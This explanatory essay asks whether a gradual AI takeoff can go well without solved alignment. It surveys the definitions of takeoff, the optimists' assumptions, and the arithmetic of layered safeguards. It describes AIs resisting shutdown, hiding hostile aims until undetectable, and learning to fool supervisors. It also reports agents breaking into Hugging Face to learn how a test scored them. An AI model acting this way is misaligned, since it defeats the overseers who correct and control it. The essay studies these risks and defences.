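# Can a gradual, economically driven AI takeoff go well without solved alignment?

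## What do "gradual takeoff" and "solved alignment" mean?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it and transforms the economy. A takeoff is gradual if it takes years or decades and has large economic effects before anyone builds the most powerful systems. An AI is aligned if it acts as its makers and users intend. Nobody knows how to guarantee alignment in systems much more capable than people. Some researchers and company leaders still expect a gradual takeoff to go well, because problems would appear while they were small and several imperfect protections would together catch most of them. Others think a gradual takeoff would still end in disaster, only later. They disagree partly because people use "slow" and "solved" to mean several different things.

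### How to time a takeoff

The obvious way to measure a takeoff's speed is by how long it takes. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from a roughly human-level system to one vastly more intelligent than all of present humanity put together. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, lists his categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. But there may be no particular date on which a system becomes "human-level", because AI may pass people in some fields long before it does in others.

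In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) instead defined takeoff speed by economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3% a year, Christiano's baseline, output takes about 23 years to double. He also expects an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before a two-year one (41%). A takeoff that fails the four-year test is fast. For example, growth might jump from 3% to 3,000% without stopping anywhere near 30%.

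Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anybody builds the real thing. The test leaves out the view that AI will never push world growth to a very high level. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Matthew Barnett's survey of the vocabulary, lists this view as "no takeoff". Barnett suggests 30% in a year as a rough mark for very high growth.

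A takeoff that counts as "slow" on this test is still very fast by ordinary standards. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with a simple model in which AIs can do everything human workers do and total output is the sum of human and AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year while human output stays at 100. The table shows the results, with year 0 as the year when AI output equals human output.

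| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 101 | |
| −3 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| −2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| −1 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between year −4 and year 0, and a little ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so this world passes the test for a slow takeoff. Yet growth would rise from 7% to 100% in three years. By Bostrom's timescales, a transition of that length would be no slower than moderate, and a government that needs five years to write and pass a law would miss most of it.

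### Speed, smoothness and economic effect

People also use "slow" when they mean "continuous". Progress is continuous if it has no sudden jumps. Barnett follows the researcher Katja Grace in measuring a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Continuous progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats speed and continuity as separate axes, so a takeoff lasting decades could still include a few surprising jumps.

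Raymond Arnold complained in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024) that the word "slow" will lead policymakers to assume that powerful AI is a long way off. He weakly expects the opposite, because smooth progress produces useful AI early, and that AI helps to build the next, which could bring the whole process forward. He prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". Continuity and slowness also help safety in different ways, and a takeoff could easily be continuous without being slow. Continuity makes it more likely that a safety method tested on one system will still work on the next, slightly stronger one. Slowness gives people time to notice a failure and respond.

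Definitions of takeoff also differ in whether they measure what AI can do or what it has done to the economy. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* defines takeoff by capability, as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimates that this will take about three years, though firms may take much longer to put such systems to work. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra prefers to measure how many years' worth of progress, at the old human pace, physical technology makes in each calendar year. She suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a very long time to change much in the physical world.

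The sharpest objection to Christiano's test also concerns the gap between capability and output. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, went through *Takeoff speeds* line by line in a debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expects world output to stay close to its trend until an abrupt end. He argues that regulation and habit hold back the economic use of each new system. His example is that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour changes little, because the rest of the delay is bureaucratic. If he is right, capability might climb quite smoothly inside a few laboratories with nothing unusual in the growth statistics. Hopes for a gradual takeoff usually depend on economic gradualness, which voters and regulators can see.

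### What it would take to solve alignment

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about power-seeking AI, defines a solution to alignment in terms of two goals, which he calls Safety and Benefits.

Safety means avoiding a loss of control. Carlsmith says an AI has gone rogue if it does things like resist shutdown, lie about its motives or abilities, interfere with its own training or seize resources without permission, and neither its user nor its designer intended this. Humans lose control when rogue AIs come to hold most of the power in the world and people have been killed or pushed aside. Many AIs with different aims could go rogue separately, without coordinating, keep trading and fighting among themselves, and still end up with all the power between them. They also don't have to seize most of it. Carlsmith's cases range from an AI that escapes from a locked-down laboratory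 with almost nothing to a civilisation that has already handed its companies, courts and armies to AIs, which only then begin to misbehave. He does not count the handover itself as a loss of control, though it makes one easier. An economically driven takeoff would tend towards the second extreme, since people invest in AIs so that they will do the work.

Benefits means having access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases or speeding up science. Without this goal, building nothing would trivially solve the problem. In Carlsmith's terms, people avoid the problem if nobody builds superintelligent agents, and he thinks they should keep that option open even if it means losing some of the benefits. They handle the problem if they build such agents but can use them safely only for a few narrow tasks or in very tight confinement. They solve it if they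 build superintelligent agents, have both Safety and Benefits, and can safely use the agents for the main things they are good at.

This is a weaker standard than the word "solved" suggests. It doesn't require that the AI have perfect motives, that safety last forever, or that a careful developer can keep up with a reckless one. Carlsmith accepts that a solution in his sense may not be enough where competitive pressure is strong and lasting. Such a solution also doesn't guarantee a good society, because a dictatorship that used an obedient superintelligence for bad ends could satisfy both goals.

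To settle what "without solved alignment" means, we need to add justified confidence to Carlsmith's definition. If a company built a superintelligence on a hunch and it happened to behave well, the company would arguably have met Carlsmith's conditions, even though nobody knew beforehand that it would. For a decision to go ahead, solved alignment means justified confidence that even AIs far more capable than humans will act as intended, so that people can build and use them safely.

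Defined this way, "not solved" describes a gap in human knowledge, which is compatible with very different AIs. In the mildest case, the AI broadly wants what its makers wanted but is unreliable, and sometimes ignores an instruction or overstates what it has done. A partly aligned AI mostly behaves as intended, but its aims are not reliably the ones its makers were after. It might treat people decently for as long as doing so barely hinders its own aims. In the worst case, the AI has hostile aims and behaves well because it expects to be caught otherwise. Yudkowsky gives a reason to take this case seriously even if abilities grow smoothly. He argues that an AI that can conceal 95% of what it is doing has every reason to wait, but has reason to act once it can conceal everything. A small gain in ability could then produce a large change in behaviour, and before that change the hostile AI and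 the well-meaning one might look much the same from outside.

### Layered safeguards

If no single method gives confidence, a natural response is to combine several imperfect ones so that one can stop what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth, and a plainer name is layered safeguards. A block of flats, for example, has wiring that meets the code, smoke alarms, sprinklers, fire doors and a nearby fire brigade. Each of these fails fairly often, as when batteries run flat or tenants wedge the doors open, but a fire has to get past all of them before it kills many people. For an AI system, the layers might be training that rewards the intended behaviour, tests before release, people and other AIs who monitor what the system does, limits on the machines and money it can reach, and a reliable way to switch it off.

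Layered safeguards can all fail together. A landlord who skips all maintenance will eventually have dead alarms, dry sprinklers and jammed doors in the same building at the same time. Such a common-cause failure, in which a single event or weakness defeats several safeguards at once, can undo most of the protection the layers were supposed to add. CeSIA points out that if most advanced AI systems are variations on a few designs, a basic flaw in the shared design could affect all of them together. That would include any AIs used to monitor the others. Unlike a fire, an AI with hidden aims could also study the safeguards against it.

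### Three different hopes

People who expect things to go well without a solution in hand do not all expect the same thing.

Some expect to muddle through, coping with problems as they come up in a decentralised world, without ever having a complete solution. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025), Arnold describes this as "business continues sort of as usual in a decentralized fashion, just faster". For the sake of argument, he grants optimistic assumptions that include fairly kind AIs, informative experiments on near-human systems and strong defences against runaway ones. He still guesses that most biological humans would die out some 10 to 80 years later, though he isn't very confident. In the discussion under the essay, a reader defends muddling through on grounds of humility. The reader argues that somebody who saw an early steam engine in 1712 and tried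 to plan a safe path to the present could not have foreseen electricity or nuclear weapons, and that the plan would probably have made things worse. He sees no better alternative to muddling through, though he does not claim that it is likely to work.

A second group wants the safeguards to hold long enough for early AIs to help solve alignment for later ones. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the thinking at OpenAI from the outside. On this account, building an AI that helps with alignment research is much easier than solving alignment, and checking such research is easier than doing it. If each generation is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can use a system they already trust to help align the next one, and repeat. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a version with a single handover, in which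 people create a reliably aligned replacement for human researchers and leave the remaining problems to it. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan...*, attributes the idea to every major AI company. This approach depends on the first trusted system actually being trustworthy, and on there being enough time between generations to do the work.

Lastly, AIs might turn out aligned even though nobody could have proved it in advance. Another reader of Arnold's essay described the optimists' case this way and objected that Arnold had argued against a different scenario, a world full of mostly misaligned AIs that are only a bit nice. *Alignment will happen by default* supports the optimists, arguing that existing models cheat and scheme much less than the older theory of misalignment predicts. It also acknowledges the main objection, that these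 models are not yet capable enough to take over, so their good conduct may show little about systems that are. Rohin Shah, who heads safety and alignment research on general AI at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in December 2025 that he finds catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely, partly because he expects people to see most problems coming and thinks researchers can already work on overseeing superhuman systems.

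These hopes depend on the safeguards to very different degrees. Muddling through works only if they hold indefinitely, against AIs that keep getting stronger. The plan to use early AIs requires them to hold for some years. If AIs are aligned by default, the safeguards against rogue behaviour may hardly matter, but nobody would know that in time to do without them. One hope can also turn into another. Arnold concedes to his critics that people might well muddle through for a while and find lasting safeguards on the way, and he says he has no plan of his own without some muddling.

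## Who thinks it could go well, and what must they assume?

People who hope a gradual takeoff can go well without solved alignment seldom write down their assumptions. The most explicit list is by a critic, Raymond Arnold, who wrote it for the sake of argument in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*.

### Arnold's list

Arnold asks his readers to imagine a world in which:

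- governments cannot agree to halt AI development or to control the takeoff jointly;
- superintelligent AI is moderately likely to be somewhat nice;
- researchers run many experiments on AIs near human level, and the results are a reasonable guide to AIs somewhat above it;
- people manage to step up their control over AIs as these pass human ability;
- they use the controlled AIs to build defences that detect and stop any system trying to improve itself explosively;
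- nobody fully solves alignment, because nobody can trust the AIs that would be clever enough to help;
- alignment is still unsolved when groups of powerful, partly aligned AIs dominate the solar system.

The scenario assumes that AI development doesn't halt and alignment isn't solved. Everything else on the list is favorable, and Arnold adds more favorable conditions. In his early AI economy, the Earth is a protected zone and something like property rights still exists, although the AIs trade in ways too fast and complicated for ordinary people to take part. He takes much of this from *Accelerando*, a novel in which a planetary immune system that developed from the World Health Organization stops a million outbreaks of runaway self-copying machines from spreading.

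In a footnote, he calls all of this world's starting assumptions "very unrealistic". He is pessimistic about it because he argues that evolution would eventually lead the AIs keenest to seize resources to crowd out the rest. He allowed more time in an earlier post that he partly reused, *Factorio, Accelerando, Empathizing with Empires and Moderate Takeoffs*. In its most optimistic case, human-level AI took several decades and the last of the old human world disappeared perhaps a few centuries later.

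The list leaves out two things that a real version of this world would need: somebody to pay for the control and the defences, and defences that don't all share a weakness. The defences would also have to work an enormous number of times. If each of a million outbreaks independently had a one-in-a-million chance of getting through, the chance of stopping them all would be only about 37%.

### Getting through by luck and ordinary precautions

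Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that people might avoid an AI takeover even if they handled the problem badly. He assumed that the fields studying catastrophic misalignment would stop growing and make no surprising discoveries. Even so, he thought the chance of avoiding a takeover was "nontrivial", meaning more than 10%. He compared the likely safeguards to a bed net with large holes, which may still prevent malaria.

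His story has two stages. First, somebody has to build AIs of roughly human ability that are safe enough to use. Karnofsky thought this could turn out to be trivial or extremely hard, depending on things nobody knew. Much depends on how accurately trainers reward good behaviour, since an AI that can score higher by fooling its supervisors will learn to fool them. What the AI learns from the rewards also matters. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing probably already has the ordinary concept of doing what its supervisor hopes for. A little further training might make it aim for that, or it might make it aim to seem to do well.

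Trainers can approve each step of a task or only the final result, and rewarding only results leaves more room for hidden cheating. When Karnofsky wrote, the leading models had learned mostly by predicting text and very little through reward, which he counted as good news. He guessed that the mix would get worse, and companies now rely much more on rewarding results. Finally, it is uncertain whether capable AIs tend to form ambitious aims of their own, but he saw no clear sign that the training methods of the time would produce such aims.

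Known precautions could improve the odds. A company might train watchdog AIs to argue that other AIs are dangerous, and have people check a random sample of the arguments in depth. It might search hard for situations in which a model misbehaves and train the misbehaviour away. Or it might find a way to penalise signs of dishonesty inside the model, although this could teach the model to disguise them. Karnofsky thought companies might do a good deal of this work for commercial reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits. He expected several of the methods to work less well on AIs far above human level.

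The second stage begins once safe AIs of human ability exist. Somebody could still build a stronger, less safe AI, and as costs fall, a careless or malicious developer becomes more likely to do so. But the safe AIs would add a great deal of labour to safety research, and Karnofsky named several developments that might each be enough. The AIs might find a cheap alignment method that keeps working as systems get stronger. They might demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments set and enforce standards. Or they might become so good at finding and repairing security holes that defenders could contain even extremely capable systems. Safety research would have to keep up with capability research only until one of these happened. After that, misaligned AIs would be rare, and the far more numerous aligned AIs would help people to keep them rare.

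Karnofsky expected a takeoff that was explosive by historical standards, perhaps with only months between AIs of human ability and far stronger ones. He thought this story might need only those months, rather than decades, if AIs did most of the work. Alignment would be easier if AI research mainly produced more AIs of human ability, but he suspected that it was more likely to make each AI far smarter and so harder to align.

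He also listed the main objections he had heard. AIs might become far more capable than their supervisors before anyone had built safe human-level ones. Human-level ability might bring misaligned ambitions. Or a few misaligned AIs might be able to cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones greatly outnumbered them. He gave each objection less than a 50% chance of being right, but together they could still make a good outcome unlikely. If each independently had a 40% chance of being right, and any one of them were fatal, the chance that none was right would be about 22%. Karnofsky did not say that any one would be fatal, and 22% fits his claim of more than 10%, but it would still mean that things would probably go badly.

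### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, are more confident, largely because they reject the idea of a rapid takeoff. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades because firms, workers and regulators change slowly. Research could move fast, but they argue that a sudden advance in a laboratory has little effect until somebody turns it into a product and other people reorganise their work around it. They do not use "normal" to mean minor, and their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title.

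They expect to avoid disaster by limiting what AIs have the power to do. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a sufficiently capable AI will gain power whatever anybody does, so they concentrate on making sure that it would use the power well. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on stopping it from gaining the power. Their proposals come mostly from existing engineering practice:

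- give each AI access only to what its task requires;
- monitor it while it works and audit it regularly;
- make its actions reversible where possible;
- install cut-outs that stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold;
- have simpler and more reliable AIs oversee more capable ones.

They predict that controlling AI will become a growing share of human work. Market forces would drive most of this growth, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. Regulation would require control where market forces don't.

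They rely much less on the model itself behaving well. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the customer will use it for marketing or phishing. So the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, in email filters, web browsers, operating systems and staff training. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that such defences will also protect people from a misaligned AI.

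Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could find out whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a similar kind of risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is different, because its probability reflects events that nobody can foresee, and more observations would not settle it. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't show that the risk of misalignment is small, since an asteroid can be on course to hit the Earth before astronomers have measured its path well enough to know.

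Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risk to be small because a firm does not trust a new system with important decisions until it has performed well on less important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anybody put it in charge of a factory. This argument works well against an AI that misunderstands what people want, but much less well against one that understands perfectly and behaves until the stakes are higher, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is an engineering problem, and that defenders can look inside a model and use AI to search for deception. Their argument needs detection to keep ahead of deception, and I don't know of a reason why it must.

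Proponents of this position acknowledge that their analysis leaves out military AI and that they do not know what would follow the world they describe. They also assume that AIs will not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI assistance. If that assumption is wrong, they lose much of their reason for confidence in human control. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to their reasoning from past technologies. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions.

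Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies for resilience, which means acting now to help society cope with later surprises. They reject attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. These might help contain a superintelligence, but they would also concentrate power and leave everybody else less able to defend themselves. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on the same work, Narayanan says of the world's readiness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

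In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AIs that carry out tasks by themselves, got onto the internet during a test. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was scoring them. Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a system, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They maintain that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in. They also see the episode as evidence for gradualism, because the misconduct came to light while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done.

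The concession changes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about incentives. In the 2025 essay, they expected that firms would mostly want careful control for their own benefit. They are now cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability if companies invest enough in it, and they want governments to make companies liable for what their agents do. On this view, people need to create the incentive to pay for safeguards. The argument about adoption also has a gap, because these agents did their damage before any customer had decided whether to trust them.

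### The case for muddling through

Arnold claims in his essay that nobody has described a way to avoid a bad future without some process of almost godlike power. The commenter who compared the present with the age of the first steam engines agrees, but adds that nobody has described a plausible way to do it with such a process either. If people began to concentrate power over the future today, the commenter argues, that power would go to those best placed to take it, whom the commenter considers cruel and unenlightened. The commenter also thinks a permanent authoritarian regime might be worse than no future at all.

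Arnold accepts much of this in his reply. He adds his own examples of failed foresight, including the invention of communism and an environmental movement that obstructed nuclear power while dirtier fuels did more damage. But he thinks planners can still rule some things out. Someone who saw the first steam train and didn't realise that everything was about to change would have planned for entirely the wrong world, even though nobody could have predicted the details.

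The comparison with steam is also weak because steam engines had no plans of their own, and the people who mishandled them usually survived to try again. Defenders of muddling through respond with the example of aviation. Investigators study each air crash, and engineers use the findings to make the next aircraft safer. Laboratory research could not have foreseen all those failures. On this view, a pause to make AI safe before anybody uses it would fail, and a permanent ban would need something like a totalitarian state to enforce it. The remaining option is to fix problems as they appear, ideally while they are small.

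Even an air crash that kills hundreds of people leaves investigators alive and wreckage to study, so people can learn from it. The break-in at Hugging Face was a failure of this kind, and several of Narayanan and Kapoor's revisions are lessons one would hope people draw from one. Learning from failures stops working if the first really serious one leaves nobody able to correct it, or if the AI being repaired learns to avoid detection. Machine learning researchers have often expected that people would try many things and something would work. Some of their critics reply that, on a problem this hard, trial and error would only find solutions that appear to work.

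Arnold told a commenter who thought AIs might simply turn out to be aligned that he wasn't arguing against that view. He was arguing against the belief that people could do without permanent safeguards, or could put off building them until insufficiently friendly AIs already controlled the solar system. Rohin Shah expressed similar optimism to the commenter's in an interview with Asya Bergal, some years before his conversation with Wiblin, when he put the chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention at about 90%. He also expected AIs to become easier to interpret as they grew more powerful, because they would increasingly use the same concepts as people. If he is right about that, people would have a better chance of noticing a misaligned AI before it became dangerous.

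Even obedient AIs would not guarantee a good outcome. Another commenter on *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* considers a world in which many people own superintelligent AIs that follow instructions. The most ruthless owners would have an advantage, since whoever attacked first might win. To prevent this, the owners would need an enforceable agreement that nobody may order an AI to build weapons or improve itself in secret. The commenter doesn't know whether such an agreement is possible. People who owned no AI would depend on the owners being willing to provide for them, though this would cost very little by then.

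### What each position needs

Six assumptions recur in these arguments, though usually in different words. The table lists them alongside the positions above and the plan to have early AIs solve alignment for later ones.

| Assumption | Muddling through indefinitely | Karnofsky's two stages | AI as normal technology | Early AIs solve alignment | AIs turn out aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pace is gradual | Needed | Helpful, but months might do | Needed for economic use, not for research | Needed between generations of AI | Not needed |
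| Safeguards fail separately | Needed | Needed in the first stage | Needed | Needed for some years | Not needed |
| Somebody has reason to pay for safeguards | Needed | Needed at a modest level | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Warnings are informative | Needed | Helpful | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Defence keeps up with attack | Needed | Needed, with aligned AIs in the majority | Needed | Needed until the solution arrives | Needed against malicious users |
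| People keep a lasting claim on wealth | Needed | Outside his claim, which covers only takeover | Needed, through continued human control | Needed, unless the aligned AIs secure it | Needed by people who own no AI |

Muddling through indefinitely requires all six assumptions in the column, which makes it a much weaker position than one that requires only one of them. If each assumption independently has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is 26%. Even at 90% each, it is only 53%.

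The assumptions are probably not independent, which helps the optimists' case. A slow pace gives people more time to learn from warnings and repair defences. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the pace is gradual. If it is, each of the other five assumptions has a 90% chance of holding, and if it isn't, each has only a 40% chance. Overall, each of the five then has a 75% chance. Multiplying the six chances as if they were independent gives about 17%, but the chance that all six hold in this example is about 41%. Even if the assumptions are closely linked, the chance that all of them hold can't exceed the chance of the least likely one.

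Alternatives, by contrast, raise the overall chance of success. If Karnofsky's three hopeful developments each had an independent 30% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 66%. But all three come after the first stage, so if that stage had only an even chance of success, the total would fall to about 33%. Similarly, somebody who doubts every position in the table can take some comfort from having five of them. But the positions share many assumptions, so an attack that outpaced every defence would undermine all five.

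## How much protection do several imperfect safeguards give?

Four of the five positions compared above need safeguards that fail independently. AI companies describe their precautions as layers, so the protection they give depends heavily on how many weaknesses those layers share.

### The layers from the inside out

The innermost layer is the model's own training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan, which starts with finding better ways to judge a model's behaviour. AIs would help humans judge it, and developers would train the model on the resulting judgements. In case this fails, the second line of defence is to treat the model as an untrusted insider and limit the harm it could do.

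The plan covers deliberate misuse by people and misalignment in the AI. It leaves out what Shah and colleagues call structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, companies and AIs, because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions. Arnold's disaster, in which the greediest AIs gradually crowd out the rest, is largely a structural risk, so one company could carry out the plan perfectly and still not prevent it.

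OpenAI made its own proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026, about two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The proposal deals with reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for doing well. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the main precautions are that developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks and should use both AI agents and human reviewers to clean up the tasks beforehand.

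The next layer of protection is testing. Shah and colleagues would first measure whether a model is capable of causing severe harm. If it is, a red team of testers acting as attackers tries to get past the protections. Shah and colleagues want this team to be separate from the people who built the protections, so that the two groups are less likely to overlook the same things. They would also give the team advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. These tests show how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but researchers still have to work out what that implies about the overall risk, so any failure rate for this layer is largely a guess. Tests also lose much of their value if a model recognises them and behaves well for that reason. OpenAI wants developers to track how often this happens and to set limits beyond which a model may not proceed.

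OpenAI would like all this evidence to go into a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use them. Under the proposal, a company would need structured safety documents before it continued any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal, and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

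Several senior managers would review the documents, and each could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The vetoes may not amount to separate layers of protection, because the reviewers would read the same documents, work for the same company and face the same deadlines. If the documents left out a danger, all the reviewers might well miss it.

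Unlike the September proposal, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers what happens after training, when staff and customers use the model. It describes four layers of protection, but OpenAI relies on some more than others at each stage. During training, when OpenAI is less sure that a model is aligned, it relies mostly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed-off computer systems. As the model gains broader access to the world, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Counting four layers therefore overstates the protection if the layers that matter most at a given stage fail.

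Outside evaluators can also check the company's work. In October 2026, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The following month, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, the evaluators will see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

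The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised them the same access as employees. They are getting less. OpenAI may ask Apollo, one of the evaluators, to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Auditors who see only what a company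 selects may share its blind spots, and their audit would then fail in the same cases as the company's own checks.

The outermost layer protects society once an AI or its user has got past the other safeguards. Shah and colleagues give the example of using AI to quickly repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The email filters and web browsers that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on also belong to this layer.

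### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a dangerous AI, or somebody misusing one, has to get past five layers: training, testing, monitoring and access limits, outside audit, and society's defences. Suppose also that each layer fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all five layers fail together once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example, in which ten such layers fail together once in ten billion cases. Much of the appeal of defence in depth is that it can give very good protection without any single layer being very good.

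Now suppose there is also a chance, *c*, of a common cause that defeats all five layers at once. The total chance of failure becomes

P = c + (1 − c) × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅),

where each *p* is the chance that one layer fails for reasons of its own. If *c* is 2%, the total is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00001, or about 2%. This is some 2,000 times higher than before. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause, so improving the layers one by one hardly helps, as the table shows.

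| Safeguards | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Five independent layers, each failing 10% of the time | 0.001% |
| The same five, with a 2% common cause | 2.001% |
| Each layer's own failure rate halved to 5% | 2.00003% |
| A sixth layer that fails 1% of the time but shares the common cause | 2.00001% |
| A sixth layer that fails 50% of the time but escapes the common cause | 1.0005% |
| The original five, with the common cause cut to 0.2% | 0.201% |

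A sixth layer that works only half the time still halves the risk if it isn't affected by the common cause that makes the other layers fail, while a layer that works 99% of the time adds almost no protection if that cause makes it fail too. For the same reason, Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from other techniques to a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances.

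A common cause of failure is hard to notice by testing layers one at a time. In the example with the 2% common cause, each layer would fail in 11.8% of cases. A tester who assumed independence would conclude that all five fail together about once in 44,000 cases, but they would actually do so once in 50. If the tester ran two layers on the same cases, both would fail in about 3% of them, compared with 1.4% if the layers were independent. Companies should therefore measure how often layers fail together, though this can still miss a rare common cause if it doesn't occur during testing.

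One likely reason several safeguards could fail together is that they use the same AI. Shah and colleagues expect human overseers to be insufficient for very powerful systems and plan to use AIs for oversight as well. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. The shared design flaw that CeSIA warned about could then weaken training, testing and monitoring together. In its September proposal, OpenAI partly recognises this problem by asking that developers be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for instance to produce training data or score other models, so that they can undo the effects. Sienicki and Sienicki warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that failures may also become correlated across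 essential institutions if these depend on shared models or infrastructure.

Developers can also accidentally make two safeguards less independent. If a model trained to satisfy its monitor learns to disguise its dishonesty, as Karnofsky feared, the training would look successful while the monitor became less useful. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to avoid using monitoring in training. OpenAI similarly advises against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

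Rising capability may weaken every layer at once without defeating any of them completely. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap between an AI and its overseer widens. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as its models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Even if the five layers fail independently, tripling each one's failure rate from 10% to 30% would raise the chance that all five fail 243-fold, to about one in 400. OpenAI has since proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. For the first such level, it wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce this.

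### Training methods that fail together

Dung and Mai tried to find out which alignment techniques share weaknesses. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and argued through each combination. Their techniques were:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and developers train it to produce answers that people rate highly.
- **AI feedback:** an AI does the rating, following written principles.
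- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may end up performing better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, trains those AIs on the combined result, and repeats the process.
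- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world.

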